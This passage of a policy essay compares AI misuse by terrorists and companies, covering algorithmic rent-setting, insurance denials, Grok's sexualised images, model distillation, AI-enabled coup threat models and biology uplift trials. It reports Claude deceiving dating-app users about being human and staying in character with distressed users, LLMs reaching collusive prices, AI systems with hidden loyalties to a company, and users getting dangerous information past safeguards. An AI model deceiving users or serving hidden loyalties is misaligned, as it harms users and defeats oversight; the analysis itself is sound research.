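The two accounts disagree less than their tone suggests. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to improve existing methods, and former Boko Haram members describe better bombs, repairs and assaults rather than new kinds of weapon. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* interprets the study the same way. Some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, but its known use of AI has been for conventional methods.

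Byman also takes the Nigerian evidence seriously, writing in an editor's note to Juelich's December article that Boko Haram had used AI to "make itself more deadly". That claim is stronger than what her study established. Former members believe AI had this effect, and they may well be right, but nobody has measured it.

Accounts conflict about who benefits from AI. Byman and Subrahmanian think it mainly helps the less competent, but Boko Haram had been fighting for over a decade, and its leaders kept AI for trusted commanders and specialists. If Boko Haram is typical, AI may help the most experienced groups as much as it helps beginners.

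Researchers also disagree about where AI matters. Byman and Subrahmanian, like many others, give most weight to propaganda, recruitment and support work, while Juelich found one movement using AI directly in armed operations. Researchers probably noticed the propaganda first because they can read it online but rarely hear what happens in a camp. Still, one movement's secret AI unit does not mean that every group has one.

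A small improvement from AI can cause many additional deaths if a group attacks often. Suppose a small cell carries out one attack, and AI doubles the deaths from five to ten. Suppose also that an insurgent group carries out 300 attacks a year, killing two people in each, and AI makes it 5% deadlier. The insurgents kill 30 more people that year, while the cell kills five more. Byman and Subrahmanian also write that small improvements matter where a capable group already attacks often. Boko Haram is one such group, and its factions sometimes attack the same military target within a single week, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*.

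Small gains can also multiply. The number of people a group kills in a year is the number of attacks it attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average number of deaths per successful attack. If AI raised each of the three by 5%, deaths would rise by almost 16%. In practice, a shortage in one area can cancel a gain in another. A group that plans attacks faster but has no more explosives may have better plans without carrying out more bombings.

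### What a 5% or 20% rise would mean

Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 incidents in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* (2026). Nearly half died in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, as Africanews' *Sahel accounts for nearly half of all terror related deaths* (2026) reports. The institute counts violence by non-state actors, including both insurgents and lone attackers. The figures for the Sahel below assume about 2,700 deaths.

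| Region | Deaths in 2025 | Extra deaths from a 5% rise | Extra deaths from a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 5,582 | About 280 | About 1,120 |
| Sahel | About 2,700 | About 135 | About 540 |
| Western countries | 57 | About 3 | About 11 |

If terrorism rose by 20% worldwide, it would kill more than a thousand additional people a year, even if every attack stayed within the moderate band. Few of those deaths would occur in the countries where most of the debate about AI and terrorism takes place.

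For AI to raise the world total of terrorism deaths by 20%, groups responsible for half of those deaths would have to become 40% deadlier. If the groups that use AI seriously are responsible for a quarter of the deaths, and it makes them 20% deadlier, the total rises by 5%. Nothing in the Nigerian evidence suggests that so many groups would become 40% deadlier, but a 5% rise in total deaths seems possible if the training spreads.

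It could spread, since Islamic State's trainers already travel between its branches. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, may also have used AI to modify its drones. Broekaert and Clarke treat this as unproven because researchers inferred it from what the drones could do.

Yearly death totals can't show whether AI has made terrorist groups deadlier, because they change too much for other reasons. Deaths fell by 28% in 2025, to the lowest figure since 2007, even though Boko Haram and perhaps other groups were using AI by then. Most of the fall was in sub-Saharan Africa, and deaths in Burkina Faso fell by around 45%, according to ADF Magazine's *Terrorism index notes fewer attacks but points to entrenchment* (2026). Wars, ceasefires and changes in a group's strategy affect these totals far more than chatbots do at present. But if AI had added 5% to the number of deaths, the overall fall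 would have hidden the increase.

### Propaganda and counterterrorism

Propaganda is the terrorist use of AI most visible to outsiders, and so far it seems to have achieved little. Islamic State supporters began posting AI-generated pictures in or around 2023, according to Broekaert and Clarke. After the group attacked a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an artificial presenter. Other supporters argued about whether their religion allowed this, and later videos blurred the presenter's face. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared AI a personal duty for every Muslim, then retracted the claim. AI makes translation and video much cheaper, but Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence of larger audiences or more recruits. Most people who see extremist propaganda reject it, and there is already far more of it than anyone could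 watch. But a group does not need many converts, and a few extra recruits who turn violent would be hard to detect in statistics. Cosgrove, Livermore and colleagues (2026), in *Countering terrorist propaganda in the age of AI*, warn that AI could shorten the time between a person's first contact with extremism and an attack, leaving family or police less time to notice.

Security services also gain from AI, and they have more money and data than any terrorist group. Byman and Subrahmanian describe systems that transcribe and translate phone calls, follow vehicles in drone and satellite images, and look for suspicious purchases. Such tools could save an agency thousands of hours of listening, but they also flag innocent people, and officials may trust a computer's score more than the evidence justifies. Governments can also easily use them against their critics. Mali, where JNIM is based,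 could use its SIM-card monitoring system against terrorists or dissidents. Better sharing of existing information might help while intruding less on privacy. AI companies can see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies have secret reports, and researchers like Juelich talk to people who have left the groups. The Washington Examiner reports that Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine this information.

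## How do companies misuse AI, and how large is the harm?

Companies usually misuse AI openly, as part of their normal business. A scammer has to find each victim, but a large landlord or insurer already has hundreds of thousands of customers and can apply the same harmful practice to all of them every month. Even if each customer loses little, the total loss can be very large.

Working in the open also makes companies easier to punish. Courts can demand their internal documents, fine them and order them to change a product. But companies can fight the rules in ways that criminals can't. When the city of Berkeley banned certain rent-setting software in 2025, the software company RealPage sued, arguing that the ban violated its right to free speech.

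### Rents set by shared software

RealPage's software recommends rents to companies that own or manage large apartment buildings. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that the software used confidential information from competing landlords to set rents. The department also alleged that some of its features limited rent cuts, and that competing managers shared sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted.

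American law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but each may watch what the others charge and charge the same. Software can make this work almost as well as an agreement. In a hypothetical example, two landlords each own 100 similar apartments and can charge either $2,000 or $1,900 a month.

| Rents | First landlord lets | First landlord earns | Second landlord lets | Second landlord earns |
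|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2,000 | 90 | $180,000 | 90 | $180,000 |
| Only the first cuts to $1,900 | 99 | $188,100 | 82 | $164,000 |
| Both charge $1,900 | 92 | $174,800 | 92 | $174,800 |

If both landlords charge $2,000 and the first cuts its rent, it gains $8,100 a month until the second does the same. After that, each earns $5,200 a month less than at the start. If the second landlord takes six months to react, the first gains $48,600, and losing that takes more than nine months at the lower rents. If the second landlord's software reacts after one month, the first loses its gain within the next two months. The first landlord then has little reason to cut its rent, and the tenants keep paying $2,000 even though the landlords have never spoken to each other.

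Software that both landlords use can recommend $2,000 to each of them if it has both their figures. Confidential data makes this easier because advertised rents don't show private discounts or how many apartments are empty. Landlords do not have to follow the recommendations, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press, but the recommendations can still keep rents high if most landlords usually accept them.

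Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that pricing software can have this effect in a real market. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied stations after such software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices and how fast it reacted to rivals. Because the stations that expected to gain most might have adopted the software first, the researchers used adoption across each station's brand to help isolate the software's effect.

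Profit margins rose by about 9% on average at petrol stations that adopted the software, but did not rise at adopters without local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by about 28% if both adopted it and did not change if only one did. The rise took about a year to appear. This pattern fits software that gradually learns not to undercut a rival, and is harder to explain if the software only helped each station run its business better. A station's margin is a small part of the pump price, so pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage.

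Language models can also arrive at high prices without being told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market over 300 rounds. Each copy received past prices and its own sales, and could leave notes for itself, but it could not communicate with its rival. In a standard version of this market, a cartel would charge about 31% more than competing firms. The models' prices settled above the competitive level, and in some runs they were close to the cartel's.

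The wording of the instructions also affected prices. When the researchers reminded the models that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A manager could therefore raise prices with an innocent-looking instruction and never learn why it worked. The test used an old model in a very simple market with two sellers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real shops.

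### What the software cost renters

The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that such algorithms cost renters in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. This is the best-known estimate of the harm in rental housing, and it implies that about 4.5 million households paid more.

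The Council of Economic Advisers based its estimate on a model rather than a comparison of similar buildings with and without the software. According to its *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), the council modelled what landlords with the same software would charge if they maximised their joint profits, then subtracted what they would charge if each maximised its own. The estimate is therefore too high if landlords often ignored the recommendations or the software did not fully coordinate them. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

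RealPage also argues that its use of data lowered rents. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which opposed a proposed ban in Portland, Oregon, argued that pricing software can make a competitive market more efficient and that cities should build more housing. The council agrees that a housing shortage is the main reason rents are high. But coordination can still harm tenants during a shortage, because those with few alternatives are less able to move when the rent goes up.

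In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle the federal case without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the court's approval in May. Under the settlement, RealPage may still train its models on competitors' confidential data if the data is at least a year old and does not come from current leases. The Justice Department (2025) explained to the court that, with limited exceptions, the software may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend current rents. RealPage must also remove or redesign the features that held rents up and accept a court-appointed monitor.

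These terms deal with the sharing of confidential information, but they would not stop two programs from learning to match each other's advertised rents, as the German petrol stations' software may have learned to match fuel prices.

Renters did get money from a separate class action. On 15 October 2026 a court approved settlements of almost $360 million with 41 defendants, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the renters' law firms. The settlements cover leases over seven years, but the total is less than a tenth of what the White House economists thought renters lost in 2023 alone. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, or less than $9 per unit, Courthouse News reported. If the economists were even roughly right, landlords made far more from the software than these settlements cost them.

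### Insurance claims

A wrongly denied insurance claim can do much more harm to one person than a high rent. In November 2023, the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over a program called nH Predict. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the program for patients on Medicare Advantage, the private version of the government's health insurance for older people. The program predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database.

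The families allege that UnitedHealth used these predictions to overrule doctors and pressed its staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the lawsuit, the insurer stopped paying for his nursing-home care too early, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year until he died. UnitedHealth says the program helps staff plan care and does not decide what the insurer covers.

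The best-known number in the case is the program's 90% error rate, which the families' lawyers base on patients winning about 90% of their appeals. That figure doesn't show how often the program is wrong across all denials, because the lawyers also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Out of 1,000 denials, two patients would appeal and probably both would win, but nobody would know how many of the other 998 denials were wrong. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the true error rate is lower than 90%, but many patients with strong cases may also be too ill to appeal.

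KFF, a health research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won about 82% of the appeals, so insurers reversed roughly 300,000 decisions. Some of these patients had probably just left out a document the first time, and nobody knows how many of the refusals involved AI.

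A US Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The timing is some evidence that automation increased refusals, but the company could also have tightened its rules without any software. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let the breach of contract claims proceed. Using an algorithm is not in itself illegal, but Medicare's rules require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. The legal question is whether staff did that or just followed the algorithm's prediction.

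### Fake nudes and surveillance on sale

A company that builds a harmful tool into a popular product can expose more people to it in a week than a small app might reach in years. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to undress women in photographs that others had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

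For comparison, the IWF assessed about 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in all of 2025. But the IWF counts only illegal material, while the Grok estimate includes images of people in underwear or swimwear. The estimate also does not show how many of the images depicted real people who had not consented. Even if only a small share did, that would be a very large number of victims in less than two weeks.

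Musk blamed the users and warned that anyone who made illegal images with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded them. The users did misuse Grok, but xAI chose what it would do, and once the complaints were public the company must have known how people were using the feature. On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and it announced wider restrictions only several days later. Britain's media regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general all opened investigations that month. Since May 2026, American law has also required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, but many people may have copied a picture by then.

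Companies that sell surveillance tools reach fewer customers, but a single customer may be a government. The Israeli-Singaporean vendor that Anthropic banned at the pilot stage was apparently building for clients in the Gulf. Its software sorted social media users and recommended messages to counter their posts, and the vendor had prepared more than 255 fake accounts. A ban by one AI developer is a weak penalty for such a company because it can switch to another model, and the government that would have to prosecute the company may be its customer.

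### Chatbots and their users

Sometimes the people harmed are a product's own users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different ages and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

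In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them. Many people have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, and some may have felt better after the conversation. But if ChatGPT made matters worse for one in a thousand of them, that would be about 1,200 people a week.

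Whether this counts as corporate misuse depends on whether OpenAI knew of a serious danger and hid it to keep its users. The states' case depends largely on the claim that it did, which they have not yet proved.

A Chinese app studio that Anthropic banned is a much clearer case. It ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised that everyone on them was human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 characters played by Claude talked to at least 25,000 people. About three in four profiles were AI characters, and the rest were real people whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media. Users had to buy more messages when they ran out, so the studio could earn money from every fake conversation.

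The studio told Claude never to admit it was automated, and tracked which users had begun to suspect this. Some users told their match about a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character. Claude occasionally recognised the harm in its written reasoning, but it never refused to continue. The scheme resembles a romance scam, except that the victims found it in an ordinary app store. Anthropic does not report how much users paid.

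### Copying a rival's model

Companies can also use AI to wrong each other. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers often distill their own models legitimately, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude. In September 2026, it accused seven Chinese companies of copying Claude through fake accounts, middlemen or purchased transcripts.

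| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same to customers who used certain coding tools |
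| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already copied |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude |
| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Resold access to American models through a shell company, probably to collect the conversations |

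The exchanges total about 190 million, but Anthropic gives no estimate of what it lost. At an average of ten cents per exchange, which is only a guess, the bill would have been $19 million. The larger loss would come from customers who choose a cheap copy over the original, which is much harder to estimate.

Other people were harmed as well. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, but their requests were going to an American company. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, submitted footage of a single person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek passed on requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards do not carry over to copies of its models. In its own research, a model distilled from copied conversations could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when those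 conversations contained little about either.

Anthropic is both the accuser and the alleged victim, and it competes with all seven companies. But the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint warning on 8 September 2026, which named six Chinese companies, five of them also on Anthropic's list. The agencies described attacks on OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the fake accounts and the attempts to bypass the developers' controls. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the attacks.

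TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article for the state-run Global Times, reports Tian Feng's argument that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wants to protect its monopoly. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too. Even if the whole industry uses distillation, that does not answer the charge about fake accounts. But Anthropic has also taken other people's work without permission. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

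The first known official action against any of the seven companies concerned user data rather than copying. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's internet regulator summoned all seven and began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot because their users' data may have reached Anthropic. The regulator had not decided on a penalty by 22 September. Alibaba, which ran by far the largest campaign, was not its focus.

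### Do companies do more harm than terrorists?

Measured in dollars, corporate misuse of AI probably does more harm than terrorists' use of it, though the comparison is crude. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, the roughly 280 extra deaths a year from a 5% rise in terrorism worldwide would equal a loss of about $3.6 billion. This is slightly less than the White House estimate of the harm from rent-setting software in the United States alone.

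However, higher rents are a very different harm from deaths, because most of the extra money went from tenants to landlords and could in principle be returned. The $3.8 billion estimate may also be too high, and some landlords would have found other ways to coordinate. But it covers only one kind of software and leaves out harm from insurers, chatbots and fake sexual images.

Nobody has published a reliable count of patients who died because an algorithm led an insurer to stop paying for their care. These deaths could outnumber those from all the extra terrorism that AI enables, because Medicare Advantage covers over 30 million people, many of them frail, and a very small increase in their risk of death could be enough. The number could also be close to zero if families, hospitals and appeals make up for most bad decisions.

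Corporate harm rarely counts as misuse, partly because of how researchers define the term. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) sorted cases from the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,200 incidents. She counts a case as misuse only if a user does harm that the developer did not intend. A company that builds a harmful product therefore falls into another category, "harm by design", which also covers weapons and apps that make fake nudes. Where the company's intentions are unclear, she assumes the harm was unintentional, because outsiders can't see how the company made its decisions. This rule is reasonable for sorting incidents, but it moves many disputed corporate cases out of the deliberate categories.

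The database also relies on journalists, who prefer striking events. A chatbot that helps plan a bombing is more newsworthy than a rent that is $70 too high, and the tenant may never know that software raised it. AI developers' threat reports cover customers who break the developer's rules, but not the developer's own products. When companies settle without admitting wrongdoing, as RealPage did with the government, there is no verdict to put in a database.

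### Old wrongs with new tools

Many people would object that this is ordinary business wrongdoing. Landlords, insurers and manufacturers overcharged, refused claims and hid dangers long before AI, and competition, contract and consumer protection laws already cover this. RealPage's software is also much older than ChatGPT. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far depended only weakly on a model's capability, and many of her cases involve simple systems that do one job. If she is right, companies may do just as much of this harm even if AI stops improving.

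The objection is right about the motives and many of the laws. But fraud is also older than AI, and fraudsters who use ChatGPT still count as misusing it. The same test of uplift should apply to companies. Cartels used to fail because members secretly cut their prices and the others took months to find out, and software can remove much of that delay. An insurer that wanted to refuse more claims once had to pay more people to review them. The uplift is probably largest for Grok's images, since X could not have hired enough people to edit millions of photographs in 11 days. It is smallest where a company could easily have done the same with a spreadsheet.

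More capable AI could also increase the uplift from pricing software. RealPage had to persuade landlords to buy a specialised product and share their data. A small shop can now ask a general-purpose model to set its prices, and if its competitors use the same model, they may all get similar advice without anyone having designed it that way. This would be hard to prosecute because the shops would have made no agreement, and perhaps nobody would have intended the result.

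### A company with AI that nobody else has

Everything described so far fits a moderate estimate, in which corporate harm is widespread and expensive but does not bring down the political system. The main exception would be a company that used very advanced AI to seize political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how companies, heads of state or military officials could do this.

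Their argument starts from the fact that a coup needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and many attempts fail because too few of them cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. A company's leaders could use millions of copies of a model to plan the coup, break into government networks and design weapons. If the armed forces had already come to rely on the company's systems, those systems might also secretly serve its leaders. Employees who would have refused to take part in the coup might not know about it.

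For such a plot to succeed, the AI would have to be far better than today's at long, complicated work in the physical world. The company would also need a large lead, because a government or rival with similar AI could detect the plot and resist it. Soldiers could enter the company's data centres and officials could cut off their power, until the company's own systems controlled enough weapons to prevent this. No company has been publicly shown to have attempted this kind of plot. But a successful attempt could harm a whole population for decades, so even a low probability matters.

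This danger falls outside misuse of widely available AI because it depends on other people not having the same capability. A chatbot is useful to a fraudster even if everyone else has one, but a company planning a coup would lose much of its advantage if others had the same model. Open-weight models usually catch up within months of a closed model's release, which leaves little time to exploit a lead. A company could have longer if it kept its best model in-house. If the model also sped up the company's research, a lead of a few months could grow.

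Keeping the strongest models from the public makes them harder for criminals and terrorists to use, but it can also increase the danger of misuse by the few companies that control those models and the people who run them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that outsiders check AI systems for hidden loyalties and that no small group be able to use the most capable models without oversight. Neither measure requires developers to publish their models' weights.

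## Could one attacker cause a mass catastrophe with AI?

A weapon that one person could build with AI becomes more dangerous as the technology spreads, because each additional user might try to build it. By contrast, a company that wanted to seize power with AI would need to keep its best model to itself.

No lone attacker or small group has come close to killing a million people, the threshold for the catastrophic band. Guns, trucks and home-made bombs can't kill that many, and a large cyberattack would mostly cost money. A group with a chemical weapon would have to make and spread enough of it to reach everyone it meant to kill. Even Saddam Hussein's air force, backed by a state's chemical industry, killed about 5,000 people when it gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988. But a contagious disease spreads from one victim to the next without further effort by the attacker, which is why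 this debate is mostly about biology.

### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (useful) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

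Bostrom thinks nobody has yet invented a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, but he credits luck more than caution. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large factories, which only states have acquired so far. Physicists could not have known it would be this hard before they did the research. If anyone could have made a nuclear explosion from household materials, many cities might not have survived the twentieth century.

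The argument works even if very few people want a catastrophe. Suppose one person in ten million would kill millions if it were easy. In a world of eight billion, that is about 800 people. If each had a 1% chance of succeeding in a given year, there would be about eight catastrophes a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance, there would be about one every 1,250 years. If the police halved the number of willing people, the expected number of catastrophes would also halve, but new technology could in principle make it thousands of times greater by raising each person's chance of success.

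This calculation gives every willing person the same chance of success, but very few people both want to cause a mass catastrophe and are able to. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) cites Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, for this point. Learning to work with viruses takes years, usually in institutions where colleagues might notice something wrong. People who complete that training also tend to have careers and families to lose. An AI model that supplied the expertise could remove this protection, even if no more people wanted to cause harm.

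### Who would want to?

Most terrorists would not try to cause a mass catastrophe. They want political change and depend on supporters, whom an epidemic would kill along with everyone else, as Byman and Subrahmanian note in their CSIS brief. Even Osama bin Laden spoke of weapons of mass destruction as a deterrent. In November 2001 he told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons and might use them if America did so first, according to Peter Bergen's article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He was almost certainly bluffing about the nuclear weapons. Others in the movement wanted fewer limits, and in 2003 a militant Saudi cleric issued a religious ruling approving the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians.

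The clearest exception is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end and that his followers would survive. Aum tried to make biological and chemical weapons. In March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

The FBI recently began using the category "nihilistic violent extremists" for people without a conventional cause. Its definition, which Byman and Subrahmanian quote, covers criminals whose goals come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a wish to make it collapse. They have no supporters to protect, so they lack the usual reason for restraint.

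But the category covers far more than people who want to end the world. The FBI also uses it for online networks such as 764, whose members coerce children into hurting themselves. Someone can hate society without wanting to spend years on a secret laboratory project. The Palm Springs bomber, who believed that people should not be born, came closer to wanting humanity to end, but he bombed a fertility clinic and killed only himself.

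In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman found that several terrorist groups and other violent actors had shown an interest in destroying humanity, but that their ambitions far exceeded their abilities. Destroying humanity directly would take extraordinary capability. A group with modest means could instead sabotage humanity's defences against some other disaster, or set off a wider breakdown, but this would end humanity only in very unusual circumstances. Kallenborn and Ackerman judged the overall likelihood extremely low in the near to medium term, though not zero. Extinction is a much higher threshold than the catastrophic band, however, since a disease could kill ten million people without putting humanity in danger of extinction.

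Sometimes one person has both the ability and the will to attack. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Some of the letters told the recipient to take penicillin, which suggests the sender did not want to kill as many people as possible. If the FBI was right, the case shows that years of training do not screen out everyone willing to kill, and that a skilled attacker may have limited aims.

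Some people therefore meet the first condition, but probably very few. Nobody can count them, because most would never act and those who do usually choose something easier.

### Why past attempts failed

Aum is the best test of how hard it is to make such weapons, because it had money, land, laboratories, and many scientists and engineers among its members, much more than a lone attacker could hope for. Yet its biological programme is not known to have killed anyone. In 1993 members sprayed what they believed was deadly anthrax from the roof of their building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have caught the disease. The sarin was deadlier, but one man with a truck in Nice killed about six times as many people as the subway attack did.

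Three things have mainly stopped such projects: a lack of hands-on skill, of materials and of ways to test the result.

People learn much of laboratory work by doing it beside someone experienced. A written procedure can be correct and still fail for a beginner, who may not notice the mistake until days later and then has to guess which step went wrong. Materials are also hard to get, because governments restrict access to the most dangerous pathogens and many suppliers check their customers. Even a group with the skill and the materials would need to know whether its product worked. States have tested weapons on proving grounds and in animal experiments. A secret group that tries anything similar risks infecting its own members or attracting attention, and without tests it may attack with something harmless, as Aum did.

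State programmes overcame these problems by employing many people. Anthropic recounts that the Soviet Union's Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. No terrorist group can recruit on that scale or hide its purpose from so many staff.

AI could help most with the first barrier. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that models able to explain why an experiment failed could help non-state groups obtain biological agents sooner. A good supervisor gives a student much the same help, but can also watch the student do the experiment. Neither a model nor a supervisor can supply a pathogen that the student is not allowed to have.

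### What the laboratory trials found

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post from METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI abilities. The post is by one of the researchers behind a trial that tested whether this knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory.

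Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the trial, the largest and longest of its kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete standard molecular biology tasks. Together, the tasks represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters on dangerous biology switched off.

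AI made no measurable difference to the main result. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the full set of core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With numbers that small, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate.

The AI group did better on 16 of 17 smaller parts of the work, although Active Site describes this only as a positive trend. Such a lopsided result would be very unlikely by chance if the parts were independent, but the same people did all of them, so a few talented participants in one group could have affected many of the comparisons. The most reasonable reading is that mid-2025 models helped beginners somewhat with individual steps, but too little to get many of them through the whole sequence.

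Another trial, published in early 2026, found a much larger effect on biology tasks that people do on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. Experts using only the internet had also taken four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat them on three. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information that could be used dangerously, despite the models' safeguards.

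The two results are compatible because a model can do much of a computer task itself, whereas in a laboratory the person still has to do the work. In the second trial, the models working alone often did better than the people using them. Since the novices did not get the best out of the models, AI could become more useful to beginners simply by prompting them with better questions or taking over more of the planning, even if its knowledge of biology did not improve.

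Neither trial measured anyone's chance of making a weapon. Active Site's trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants were given a working laboratory and legal materials and had no need to hide what they were doing. It was also harder in some ways, because a determined attacker could take more than eight weeks and would care more about succeeding than a volunteer does.

The study's greater weakness is that it dates from the summer of 2025, and developers of both closed and open-weight models have released several generations since then. Open models are three to seven months behind closed ones, so anyone can now download a model more capable than those the participants used. Active Site's result is good evidence that scores on written tests exaggerated what beginners could do in 2025, but weak evidence about what they can do at the end of 2026.

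In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and people with good forecasting records predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

This increase is smaller than a fivefold improvement might suggest. If novices were the only source of risk, and skill their only obstacle, the risk would also rise fivefold. The risk would only double if novices accounted for a quarter of the original risk and everything else stayed the same. But a model that helped novices that much would also help trained people, so the forecasters may have assigned novices an even smaller share. After the institute showed them Active Site's results and one another's predictions, their estimates of biological risk moved closer together. They may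 have converged because they had better information or because they copied the group, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimates are correct.

### Anthropic's five cases

The trials studied beginners, but the only detailed public evidence from a company about worrying biological work on its own models concerns experts. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases, all involving working scientists. Most had links to state institutions, and the company does not assert that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names, countries and methods.

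| Research | Who was behind it | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry | Virologists on a resale platform, for work at a military institute | Filters blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher at a credible institution outside the United States | Helped with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks |
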